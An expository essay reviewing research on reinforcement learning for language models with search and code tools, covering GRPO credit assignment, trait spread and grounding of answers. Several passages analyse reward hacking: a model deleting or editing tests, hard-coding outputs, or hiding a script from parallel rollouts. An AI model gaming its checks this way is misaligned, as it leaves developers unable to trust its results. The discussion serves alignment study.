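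Tool calls lengthen the incentivized episode. An edit at step 3 and a test at step 300 both precede the final score, so the update can credit the edit for its effect on the test. But tool calls don't by themselves extend the episode beyond that score, especially if the developer's software deletes the container when the rollout ends.

Suppose the files survive instead, and one rollout leaves behind a script that helps the next. The second rollout scores higher, but the update credits that score only to the second rollout's actions, not to the first rollout for writing the script. An update favours actions that do better from the state where their episode began, regardless of how that state came about. Carlsmith offers this kind of explanation, with some uncertainty about the details, for why simple policy gradients learned to take +1 today rather than give +10 to tomorrow's agent.

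GRPO can reward a rollout for hindering others if attempts at the same prompt run in parallel and share files. Suppose one of four rollouts writes a useful script. If the other three find it and all four succeed, every advantage is zero. If the first rollout hides the script and succeeds while the others fail, its advantage is +1.5. Running each rollout in a separate container removes this incentive and also prevents accidental interference.

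Developers can also unintentionally create longer-term incentives. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, with updates along the way. The developers then keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games for a better final one would have an advantage, even if no update rewarded the sacrifice. Similarly, if a company chose between versions of a model based on their results on month-long projects, it would be selecting for effects that no single rollout had measured. Carlsmith suspects that such selection is often much weaker than the updates.

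Forecasts are a harder case. An evaluator might score a business plan today by the profit it seems likely to bring in five years. Carlsmith doesn't count those five years as part of the incentivized episode, because the update responds to the forecast and would be the same if the profit never came. Such scoring could still teach long-range planning. One reader objected that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused, and that it rules out by definition something that may only be rare. For tool use, at least, developers can apply the concept by checking in their own software which later events can change the numbers that go into an update.

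### Long-range behaviour without a reward for it

We can't tell how far ahead a model will look just from where the incentivized episode ends. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, distinguishes non-myopia that training rewards from non-myopia that arises without reward. A model that runs one search to help with a second shows the rewarded kind. Carlsmith's coin collector would show the unrewarded kind if it ended up wanting coins for all time. Carlsmith suggests that training could select the longer-term goal because it is simpler, or leave it in place because training tolerates some imperfection.

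There is also a more mechanical route. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread because it tends to accompany success. Let s be the amount of some trait in a response and T its average over all responses. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The second term covers changes in how much of the trait a given response contains. This term is zero for traits readable from the text, since the text stays the same. Such a trait then becomes more common whenever the update favours responses that have it, whether or not the reward depends on the trait.

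In an invented example, a model with tools leaves notes in a folder to help with later tasks in 20% of its rollouts. The container disappears after each rollout, so the notes never help anyone. But the model tends to be more careful in the rollouts with notes, and 60% of them succeed, compared with 30% of the rest. If an update makes every successful rollout 10% more likely, and failures correspondingly less likely, the share with notes rises from 20% to 20.75%. Many such updates could make leaving notes a firm habit, which would look like concern for the future even though training never rewarded any effect on the future.

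Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on small models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint attributed to another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in a later evaluation. The equation tracked this change closely.

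Two things limit what we can conclude from the result. First, a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so following hints that are right half the time itself helped the model earn reward. Second, computing ω requires the model from after the update, so the equation can explain why a habit grew between two checkpoints, but forecasting the habit over a whole run would also require predicting the updates.

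The spacing of rewards may matter as well. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, an essay on goal-directed behaviour, argues that sparse rewards leave more room for instrumental behaviour. A model has little freedom in how it proceeds if an evaluator scores each of 300 steps, but if a program scores only the result, any route to that result earns the same reward, including routes the developer never considered. This freedom doesn't necessarily push the model toward instrumental behaviour, because a sparse reward is a weak training signal, as the household tasks in ALFWorld showed. Rewards for single steps can also create unwanted aims. For example, a bonus for each search gives the model a reason to search even when it already knows the answer.

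### Pursuing reward and producing it

The argument so far has been about what training reinforces, which may differ from what the model is trying to do. Turner makes this distinction in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward strengthens some of the network's computations during training, and that the trained agent need not value reward at all. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat a pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza.

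In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which improve a policy without building a separate model of the environment. GRPO belongs to the same family. Turner has since defended the claim against the many reports of reward hacking. A coding model that hard-codes the expected test outputs has found an unintended solution, which differs from pursuing reward for its own sake, for instance by searching for the input that maximizes a particular reward model's score.

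The restriction to model-free methods gives less protection than it might seem to, because a network trained by PPO can learn to plan internally, and nothing in the algorithm prevents those plans from aiming at reward. A more practical reply is that reward often fails to match task completion in ordinary training, because checking programs and raters make mistakes. In those cases, a model that tracks the reward will outscore one that tracks the task, and it can encounter them without discovering anything unusual. State-changing tools probably make such cases more common. This second reply has limited force, though, because a model whose goal was to make its tests pass would get the same reward as one whose goal was reward.

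A comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay about when training produces reward-seeking, separates two questions that are easy to run together. Does the model plan ahead? And does it treat the grading process as part of the world, and so as something it could change? Applied to a coding task with editable tests, the answers give four kinds of behaviour:

| | Treats the tests as fixed | Treats the tests as changeable |
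|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Works out which edit to the program will make the tests pass | Works out that deleting a test is easier than repairing the program |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Applies a familiar repair to a familiar error | Deletes failing tests out of habit, because that has earned reward before |

All four can earn full marks. The two in the right-hand column do the same damage to the test folder, and neither requires a desire for reward. So even if Turner is right about what models value, developers would still have to worry about models damaging their tests. The differences would appear in an unfamiliar environment, where a habit may not transfer but a planner could look for a new weakness.

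Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* states the general principle that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it selected. Some patterns also start out more likely than others. Several motivations can satisfy the selection principle equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats the desire for high reward in the current episode as only one of them, and considers some similar motivations at least as plausible.

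### Varied tasks and general strategies

If several patterns earn the same reward on a task, training on many different tasks might still favour one of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which each rollout either includes reward-seeking reasoning or relies on a skill specific to the task. In reward-seeking reasoning, the model thinks about how to get a high reward and acts on that. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score, and whichever scores better becomes more common.

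In a single environment, reward-seeking wins out over the specific skill if it starts out more effective and the skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the skill. With more environments, learning also carries over between them. Skill at filling in spreadsheets may be of little use on a travel website, but a habit of working out what the checker tests could help with both, so each environment reinforces it for the other. In the simulations, reward-seeking rose with the diversity of the environments, provided it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the specific skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more diversity it needed.

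The argument depends mostly on these conditions, and *Physics of RL* acknowledges that some of its other assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that reward-seeking rollouts gain nothing from ordinary improvement at the task. One commenter asked for the analysis to include a downside to reward-seeking. If reward-seeking depends on the specific skill anyway, improving that skill might work better than maintaining an extra layer of reasoning about the grader. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic, too, generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The number of environments can also be misleading, because the thousands of terminal environments in TMax are diverse in this sense only to the extent that they require different skills.

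Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

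For models with tools, the prediction also covers much useful behaviour. Reading the tests before editing a program works in almost any coding environment, and so does checking that a file exists before writing to it. A model takes both actions to help with later steps. Looking for a way to alter the tests would be equally general, but only if enough of the training environments allowed it. A developer who gave every environment a protected checker would remove the advantage this strategy needs to spread.

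The model's behavior before reinforcement learning starts should matter too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first. This may be relevant to a negative result in vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), which repeated an OpenAI o3 experiment on the open model Olmo 3. o3 had sided more with its grader as training went on, but this increase did not appear in Olmo 3. The two models differ in their starting points and training tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible, or whether o3 is the unusual one.

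## Training experiments with search and code execution

Search engines and code interpreters are a good place to start testing these ideas because a program can check the final answer and one tool call rarely changes what a later call returns. A Python interpreter can write files, but in the experiments below models used it mainly to calculate. These experiments can show whether rewarding only the final answer teaches a model to gather information in a useful order, but not whether the model would learn to change its environment.

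### Learning to search from one score

In early 2025 it was unclear whether rewarding only the final answer would teach a model to search. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Search-R1* with the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The models answered factual questions and could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as they reasoned, with each search returning three passages. The prompt explained how to call the search engine, but the reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the stored one.

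These are the average exact-match scores of the 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions:

| Method | Reinforcement learning | Who decides what to search for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No search | 18.1% |
| Prompted search (Search-o1) | No | The model | 20.6% |
| Reasoning without search | Yes | No search | 27.6% |
| One retrieval before answering | No | The software, using the question as the query | 30.4% |
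| Search-R1 | Yes | The model | 43.1% |

The paper's headline improvement of 41% is over the model with a single retrieval. The gain over reinforcement learning without search is 15.5 percentage points. Neither comparison isolates what the model learned about searching, because the model without search lacked the retrieved information and the model with a single retrieval wasn't trained with reinforcement learning. A fairer baseline would be a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer from passages retrieved once, which the comparison doesn't include.

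Search-R1 beat the single retrieval by an average of 16 points on the four question sets that require combining several facts, and by 8 on the three simpler sets. This offers some support for the idea that the model learned to use one search to prepare another. Results for the smaller models were mixed. The 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions made nearly all its gains on the harder sets, while the version without that training gained 5 points on the simpler sets and only 2 on the harder ones.

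The model ran more searches per question as training went on. Its responses became shorter during the first 100 updates, as it dropped filler, and then longer as it searched more, partly because they included the retrieved text. The policy-gradient derivation requires masking tool output. When Jin and colleagues trained without the mask, the average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

An exact match doesn't show that the model relied on the evidence it retrieved, and later work found that Search-R1 could become less grounded in that evidence.

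### Code in place of calculation

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), first released a month later in April 2025, ran the corresponding experiment with code. It gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a Python interpreter for competition mathematics. It first fine-tuned the model on written solutions in which code and its output replaced calculations done by hand. Reinforcement learning followed, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else, and no separate reward for code that ran successfully. The interpreter returned error messages as well as results, so a failed program could still be useful.

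On AIME 2024, the untrained model scored 26.7%. Imitation raised its score to 40.9%, and 400 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%. A text-only version, which had its own round of imitation first, reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps. On AIME 2025, the final scores were 49.3% with code and 36.7% without. The model could already write and run code after imitation, so access to the interpreter alone can't explain the later 26-point gain on AIME 2024. The outcome reward must have improved how the model used the interpreter, the reasoning around it, or both.

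By the end of training, about 98% of responses contained code, and the average response had nearly five times as many lines of code as before reinforcement learning. In the first version of the paper, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) also counted correct code across the whole test set, and the total rose from about 1,000 to 5,000. Code also appeared proportionally earlier in the responses. Yet the responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

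The model also learned to repair its own programs, although the imitation data contained no explicit examples of this. In one trace it called a function named `greedy` that it had not defined, got an error, and wrote a new program that defined it. Feng and colleagues estimated how common such repairs were by looking for words like "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one. The repair rate peaked early in training and then fell, probably because fewer programs needed repair.

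A model may write code earlier so that it has more of the trace left in which to use the result. But it would also write code earlier if it had only learned to use code wherever it once did arithmetic, without considering what comes later. Lin and Xu's bonus for early calls brought the calls forward without improving accuracy, so early calls alone don't show that a model is planning ahead.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) also found shorter traces in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a Python interpreter and a reward for the final answer, and compared it with two models that reason at length in text on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems.

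| Model | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with code | 34.4% | 1,726 |
| Qwen3-8B, text only, cut off at 10,000 tokens | 33.0% | 9,705 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, text only | 44.7% | 13,831 |

More interaction therefore doesn't have to mean more text, because a few lines of code can replace pages of calculation. But part of the difference in length comes from the starting points. Bai and colleagues began with a model that had never learned to reason at length, and they point out that the result might differ with one that had. The cut-off also limited Qwen3-8B, whose average response nearly reached it.

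Their counts of code calls give less reason to treat activity as a sign of skill. On 60 AIME problems with 16 attempts each, correct responses contained an average of 1.47 pieces of code and incorrect ones 2.11. Presumably hard problems led to both more code and more mistakes. In 36% of the incorrect responses, every piece of code ran successfully, while 39% of the correct responses included at least one that failed.

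### Testing for dependent searches

To find out whether training teaches sequential behaviour, one needs tasks in which the order of the calls matters and a measure that separates better use of the tool from better luck. The most direct attempt so far is Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, a study from April 2026. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds when each attempt may include up to T rounds of tool use. If n attempts produce c correct answers, the estimate is

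PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that 4 of 64 attempts succeed. Then the estimate is 6% for one attempt, 69% for 16, and 100% for all 64. A large k therefore measures whether the model can ever solve the question, and k = 1 measures how reliably it does so.

Raising T lets a model use the result of one search to write the next query, which raising k can't do. Take the question "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" A model that doesn't know the director has to find the name before it can search for the nationality. With only one search per attempt, it can't do both, even in a hundred attempts. Comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, also call for two searches, but the question already contains both names, so the order doesn't matter.

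Zhai and colleagues used 100 questions of each kind from the standard HotpotQA collection and, as a control, 100 mathematics problems without a tool. The search tool covered only the ten paragraphs that came with each HotpotQA question, two of them relevant, and returned the one that best matched the words of the query. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the base model, one trained to imitate 200 expert traces, and one trained on the same 200 questions by reinforcement learning (RL), using GRPO and a reward for exact matches.

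With 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, the base model solved 77 of the 100 dependent questions at least once, the imitation-trained model 73 and the RL model 81. Earlier work on mathematical reasoning had found that the base model catches up with the RL model as attempts increase. Here the RL model scored lower than the base model on a single attempt, 33.5% against 36.3%, but led from about four attempts onwards. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with tools can extend what a model can do, at least when the searches depend on one another.

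The evidence for that is weak. The RL model gained five questions and lost one. If the two models were equally good and each of those six questions were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. An RL checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78. On the mathematics control, the imitation-trained model solved five more problems than the base model, even though none of the training included mathematics. That change is larger than the four-question gain on dependent searches.

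The difference between the RL model and the imitation-trained model is better supported. Of the ten dependent questions that only one of them solved, the RL model solved nine. By the same coin-toss calculation, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

### Where the extra answers came from

If the RL model had learned to chain searches, its lead over the base model should grow as the number of permitted searches rises. The full results for the dependent questions allow a check. Each entry is the number of questions, out of 100, that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

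| Searches allowed | Base model | Imitation-trained model | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The RL model is four questions ahead with one search and still four ahead with five, because it and the model it leads each gain ten questions. The imitation-trained model gains the most from the extra searches, 19 questions, but it starts from a lower level.

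The table also shows that most of the questions did not strictly need two searches, since the base model solved 67 of them with one. It may have already known one of the facts, found the second paragraph directly because there were only ten to choose from, or guessed correctly in one of its 64 attempts. A cleaner test would keep only the questions that no model could solve with one search, but that would leave at most 33, too few to detect a difference of four or five with any confidence.

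Zhai and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning did not teach longer chains, since both models level off at two searches. They argue that it improved the model's use of what it retrieved more than it improved the searches. Their main evidence comes from 200 successful traces from the RL model, in which they measured how predictable each token was to the base model. The base model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it was choosing between, was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning. The RL model's queries therefore look much like the base model's, while its reasoning differs more.

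That is suggestive, but queries mostly repeat names from the question or the last paragraph, which probably makes them easy to predict in any model's traces. Measuring how much of the gap came from training would require the same two figures for the base model's own traces. In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues took the queries and paragraphs from one model's successful trace, removed the reasoning, and had either the same model or the other one write the answer. All four combinations produced between 10 and 12 correct answers out of about 80, so this experiment can't separate better searching from better use of the results.

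Their reading of the five newly solved questions is more informative, though anecdotal. In each, the base model found the right first paragraph but then rephrased the original question, picked out the wrong name, or wrote a query too specific to find the second paragraph. The RL model copied the linking name and searched for it. I would call this integration, as Zhai and colleagues do, but part of it was writing a better second query, since using one result well and choosing the next search well are largely the same skill in a chain of searches.

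The reward probably also taught the model when to stop searching, which has little to do with chaining. On the comparison questions, the base model's success rate for a single attempt fell from 31.6% with a limit of two searches to 18.6% with a limit of five, while the RL model's rate fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. The base model could have left the extra searches unused, but it apparently kept searching when it should have answered.

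The two models in the nine-to-one result trained on the same 200 questions, but the imitation-trained model saw one expert trace per question, built from a template, while the RL model made about 16,000 attempts of its own. Imitation also narrowed the model's behaviour. Over 64 attempts at a question, it produced an average of 15 different sequences of queries, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL model. Variety helps when one success in 64 attempts is enough, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because the imitation-trained model was also the weakest on a single attempt, at 27.4%. RL beat imitation of this particular set of demonstrations, and richer demonstrations might have done better.

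Bai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mathematics with code execution. When they allowed many attempts, the base model, prompted to use the interpreter, solved more problems than the model they had trained with reinforcement learning. The two studies differ in tool, task and starting model, and either pattern could be the exception.

### When the reward teaches a model to stop calling

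Outcome reward doesn't always increase tool use. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with Mini-o3, a vision model already trained to zoom in on parts of an image. Zooming is read-only, like search. They trained the model further on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in photographs, with a reward for the answer. The share of attempts that used the zoom fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%.

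The tool may still have helped, since a model that could never zoom during training reached only 58.1%, but the gap is small and could be noise. The gap was larger when the training objective included a term that kept the model's outputs varied. With that term, accuracy was 57.8% without the zoom and 62.9% with it, even though the model had almost stopped zooming by the end. Kim and colleagues describe the tool as scaffolding, meaning that early zooming exposes the model to useful evidence and improves its reasoning so that it no longer needs to zoom.

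Rewarding the model for zooming barely improved its accuracy. With a bonus for correct answers that used the zoom tool, the model used it in 100% of attempts and reached 59.9% accuracy, 0.7 points above the run without a bonus. It zoomed about three times as often per question as in that run, but the regions it chose overlapped just as much, so it was mostly looking at the same places again.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, traced the direction of the change to the demonstrations the model had imitated beforehand. They gave a vision model a zoom tool and a code interpreter, and prepared three sets of 2,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations that used tools contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three resulting models then went through identical reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers.

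| Calls per tool-using demonstration | Attempts using a tool, before and after RL | Accuracy with tools, before and after RL | Accuracy after RL with tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% → 75% | 59.3% → 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 59% → 21% | 47.4% → 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 51% → 5% | 43.5% → 66.2% | 68.9% |

The three models reached similar accuracy but used tools very differently. The model that used tools most did no better with them than without them, and the other two did better without them. Before reinforcement learning, the model with the longest demonstrations had scored 20 points lower when it had access to tools. Under those conditions, abandoning tools was a sensible way to increase reward.

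Hu and colleagues capture this in an idealized model of training on one question. Let I be the probability that an attempt uses a tool, C the success rate of attempts that do, and D the success rate of attempts that don't. If each attempt becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, then

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows when C is greater than D and shrinks when it is smaller. If half the attempts use a tool (I = 0.5) and succeed 40% of the time (C = 0.4), while the rest succeed 60% of the time (D = 0.6), I falls at a rate of 0.05. C depends on both the tool and how well the model handles its results. In the two-search example, training did little to encourage the first search if the model rarely followed it up. The problem is worse here, because training discourages a model that handles results badly from calling the tool at all, and the model may stop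 calling it before learning to do better.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer demonstrations taught the model to call tools without enough reasoning first. Demonstrations with one call averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before it, while those with four or more averaged 161 before each call. They filtered the long demonstrations to keep those with the most reasoning before each call, holding the total amount of imitation training roughly constant. With the strictest filter, accuracy after reinforcement learning rose on all five of their benchmarks, but tool use did not consistently rise with it.

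### What a count of calls leaves out

The chains did get longer in other training runs. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images with web search and other tools. The average number of steps per task rose from 2.27 to 4.28. Of their about 21,000 training questions, 12,700 linked two to four facts, and the model needed the answer to each part to find the next. They discarded a linked question if a single web search returned its final answer. A model that stops early usually fails on such questions, so longer searches earn more reward. On Kim and colleagues' photographs, by contrast, the model could often answer from the first look.

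The number of calls therefore depends heavily on the tasks, the starting model and any bonuses, and it can rise or fall while accuracy improves. It is also a poor measure of how the calls relate to each other. For example, a model might be asked where the director of a film was born. In one invented trace, it searches for the director, finds the name Marta Ilves, and searches for her birthplace. In another, it searches for the whole question, gets a plot summary, and searches for the same thing in different words. Both traces contain two calls, but the second call builds on the result of the first only in the trace that finds Ilves's name.

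Even the first trace doesn't show that the model planned ahead. A model that habitually looks up any unfamiliar name in the last passage would produce the same queries without planning the second search when it wrote the first. Outcome reward would strengthen that habit as readily as it would strengthen planning, because both lead to the right answer.

If a model plans, its first call should change when its opportunities for later calls change. A planner that knows it has only one search might put the whole question into it, whereas a model that works one step at a time would still ask for the director. Zhai and colleagues came close to this test by varying the number of searches allowed, but we can't tell from success rates whether the first query changed. A complementary test is to alter the returned passage, which can establish whether the model's later steps depend on it.

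## How a reward for the final answer credits earlier searches

A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model looked up the fact or remembered it, so the Search-R1 scores don't show how often correct answers depended on what the model had found. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, repeated that training and checked whether each answer appeared in the passages the model had retrieved. They also worked out how GRPO divides credit between rollouts that found the answer and those that did not.

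### Finding the answer and giving it

Liu and colleagues sort rollouts by two tests. One looks for the stored answer, or an accepted variant of it, in the text that the searches returned. The other compares the model's final answer with the stored one. Their examples cover all four combinations:

| Did a search return the answer? | Was the final answer right? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A passage names Saul Bellow as the author of *A Theft*, and the model answers "Saul Bellow" |
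| Yes | No | Passages on billiards mention white cue balls and red object balls, and the model answers that the cue ball in pool is red |
| No | No | Asked who wrote the series *Abandoned*, the model finds two films with similar titles and names the writer of one |
| No | Yes | No passage gives the direction of Earth's orbit, but the model correctly answers "counterclockwise" |

The model searched in all four cases, so a rollout without evidence may reflect a poor query or bad luck. Only the answer about Bellow is grounded, meaning that evidence retrieved during the rollout supports it. The outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the answer about Earth's orbit receives the same reward as the one about Bellow.

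### The grounding gap

Suppose GRPO samples n rollouts for a question and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A fraction p of them found the answer in their searches. Let a be the accuracy of those rollouts and b the accuracy of the rest. The grounding gap is the difference:

Δ = a − b

Let μ be the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation, by which the original GRPO divides. The advantages of the np rollouts that found the answer then add up to

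total = np(a − μ) / σ

The group average is a mixture of the two accuracies, μ = pa + (1 − p)b. Substituting it gives a − μ = (1 − p)Δ, and therefore

total = np(1 − p)Δ / σ

This is the grounding-gap identity. Every factor multiplying Δ is positive, so the rollouts with evidence have a positive total advantage only if they are right more often than the rollouts without it. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the rollouts without evidence have the same total with the opposite sign.

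For example, a group of eight rollouts might include four whose searches found the answer. Three of those four give the right final answer, as does one of the other four. Half the group is right, so the mean reward μ and the standard deviation σ are both 0.5, and each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages of the four rollouts whose searches found the answer add up to 3 − 1 = +2.

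Now suppose the searches are just as good as before, but the model remembers the fact well enough that three of the four rollouts without evidence are also right. The average rises to 0.75 and σ falls to about 0.43. A right answer is now worth about +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73, so the total for the rollouts with evidence is 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding. If all four rollouts without evidence are right, the total for the same searches drops to about −1.5.

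The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any feature of a rollout. The total is proportional to the covariance between the feature and the reward, much as in the Price equation, so replacing "found the answer" with "used the word 'however'" gives the same formula. GRPO therefore has no special bias against evidence. An outcome reward favours evidence only to the extent that evidence correlates with right answers.

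The total also leaves out much of what determines an update, because it counts each rollout only once. The policy gradient depends on every token the model wrote and on how much each token's probability changes when the weights change.

### What happened to Search-R1's answers

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by the Search-R1 method on questions from two collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They then tested it on seven collections with 51,713 questions in all. Exact-match accuracy rose on every one, and the average went from 14.0% to 37.4%. The evidence behind the answers did not improve so uniformly:

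| Question set | Searches returned the answer, before → after training | Correct answers with evidence, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.9% → 70.3% | 89.3% → 97.4% |
| TriviaQA | 60.2% → 73.6% | 86.1% → 95.5% |
| PopQA | 43.9% → 54.9% | 88.0% → 97.5% |
| HotpotQA | 42.3% → 46.9% | 76.8% → 79.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.6% → 33.8% | 46.7% → 55.1% |
| MuSiQue | 25.8% → 21.9% | 88.3% → 71.8% |
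| Bamboogle | 35.2% → 19.2% | 84.0% → 42.9% |

The last column uses a more lenient test of correctness than exact match. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its percentages convert easily to counts. Before training, the model got 25 questions right, 21 of them with evidence. After training, it got 35 right but only 15 with evidence, so unsupported right answers rose from 4 to 20. On MuSiQue, the share of right answers with evidence fell less. The model gave slightly more supported right answers than before, but unsupported ones grew faster, from about 1% of all questions to about 4%.

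Across the seven collections, accuracy more than doubled after training, but the share of correct answers with evidence barely changed. Liu and colleagues report that share as 75.0% before training and 76.9% after, using a formula that multiplies two averages. A plain average of the seven shares falls slightly, from 79.9% to 77.1%.

Liu and colleagues offer the shrinking gap as the explanation. As the model learns to guess from memory, or fails to use what it finds, rollouts with evidence lose their lead and GRPO stops favouring them. This is plausible, but three of their own results fit it poorly. GRPO computes advantages only on training questions, and the share rose on both of the collections that supplied them. In the training logs, only 2–3% of rollouts were right without evidence, so there were few correct guesses to reward. When they trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a close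 relative of GRPO, the share rose on all seven collections, from 89.3% to 92.3% overall. A larger model presumably remembers more facts, so its gap should have shrunk more.

Alternatively, the small model's new search habits may have suited the training questions but worked badly on the unfamiliar, multi-step questions in MuSiQue and Bamboogle, so it had to guess. The falling hit rates on those two sets are consistent with both explanations. The drop comes from one training run of one small model, so it shows that accuracy can rise while grounding falls, but not that this usually happens.

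### A correction of at most 10%

The identity concerns whole rollouts, but plain GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not it helped. The cue-ball search returned the information the model needed, and the model then misread it, yet GRPO penalizes the query as heavily as the answer. In a sample of rollouts from before and during Search-R1 training, 38–51% of the tokens in searches up to the first one that returned the correct answer came from rollouts that ended with a wrong answer. GRPO penalizes those tokens unless every rollout in the group got the same score.

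Grounded credit assignment, the method Liu and colleagues propose, adjusts the advantage A separately for the searches up to the first one that returned the answer, any later searches, and the final answer. For each token the new advantage is

A′ = A + 0.2 · |A| · k · c

The coefficient k is fixed in advance for each part of the rollout and each outcome. The factor c varies by token between 0 and 0.5. When k is positive, c is larger for tokens chosen with low confidence, such as an unusual word in a good query, and when k is negative, it is larger for tokens chosen with high confidence, such as a wrong year. Since k lies between −1 and +1, no advantage changes by more than 10% or switches sign.

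Suppose the cue-ball rollout has an advantage of −1. For the successful search, k is +0.5, so its penalty can shrink to as little as −0.95. For the wrong answer, k is −1, so its penalty can grow to −1.10. Now suppose the Earth's-orbit rollout has an advantage of +1. If the collection contains the answer, the method can reduce this to 0.98 for the searches and 0.99 for the remembered answer. If even test queries written using the known answer can't find it, the software excludes the rollout from the update, because the model had no evidence to find. Rollouts that neither found the answer nor gave it keep their original advantage.

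These adjustments are small, but they can matter because they all push in one direction, while the original advantages partly cancel. In the group of eight where memory had brought the total to zero, the correction can raise the credit for useful searches by up to 0.05 times the size of the advantage in each of the four rollouts with evidence. This adds at most about +0.17 to the total of zero from the outcome reward.

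With the correction, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1%, and the share of its correct answers supported by evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%. That share reached 96.0% on Bamboogle and 98.4% on MuSiQue. Searches returned the answer 64.7% of the time, up from 45.8%, but when they did, the model was right about as often as before (66.2% against 66.0%), so the improvement came mainly from finding more evidence. When Liu and colleagues stopped distinguishing searches made before the answer turned up from those made after, accuracy fell to 40.3% and the share of supported answers to 82.0%. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 6.3 points of accuracy, while its share of supported answers, already high at 92.3%, rose to 94.1%.

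The size of the effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues averaged the corrected 3-billion-parameter model over three training runs but don't report how much plain Search-R1 varies between runs. In their sensitivity tests, halving every k and halving the 0.2 scored 41.2% and 43.7%, though the two changes are equivalent under the formula. Multiplying every k by 1.5 gave 36.9%, slightly worse than no correction. Most settings beat Search-R1, so a benefit seems likely, but differences of two or three points between single runs are weak evidence.

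### What a string match can establish

All of these figures depend on searching retrieved text for the stored answer. Liu and colleagues tested how often this search misses real evidence by running it on the supporting documents that come with the HotpotQA training questions. It failed for 3.6% of questions, nearly all with yes-or-no answers, because a document that settles such a question rarely contains the word "yes". Excluding those questions, it failed for 0.04%.

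They did not measure the opposite error, in which a passage contains the answer without supporting it. About 16% of the training answers have four characters or fewer, and about 10% are just numbers, which can easily turn up by chance. Even the cue-ball example is doubtful, because the question was about pool and the white cue balls in the retrieved passage belong to kaisa, a Finnish game.

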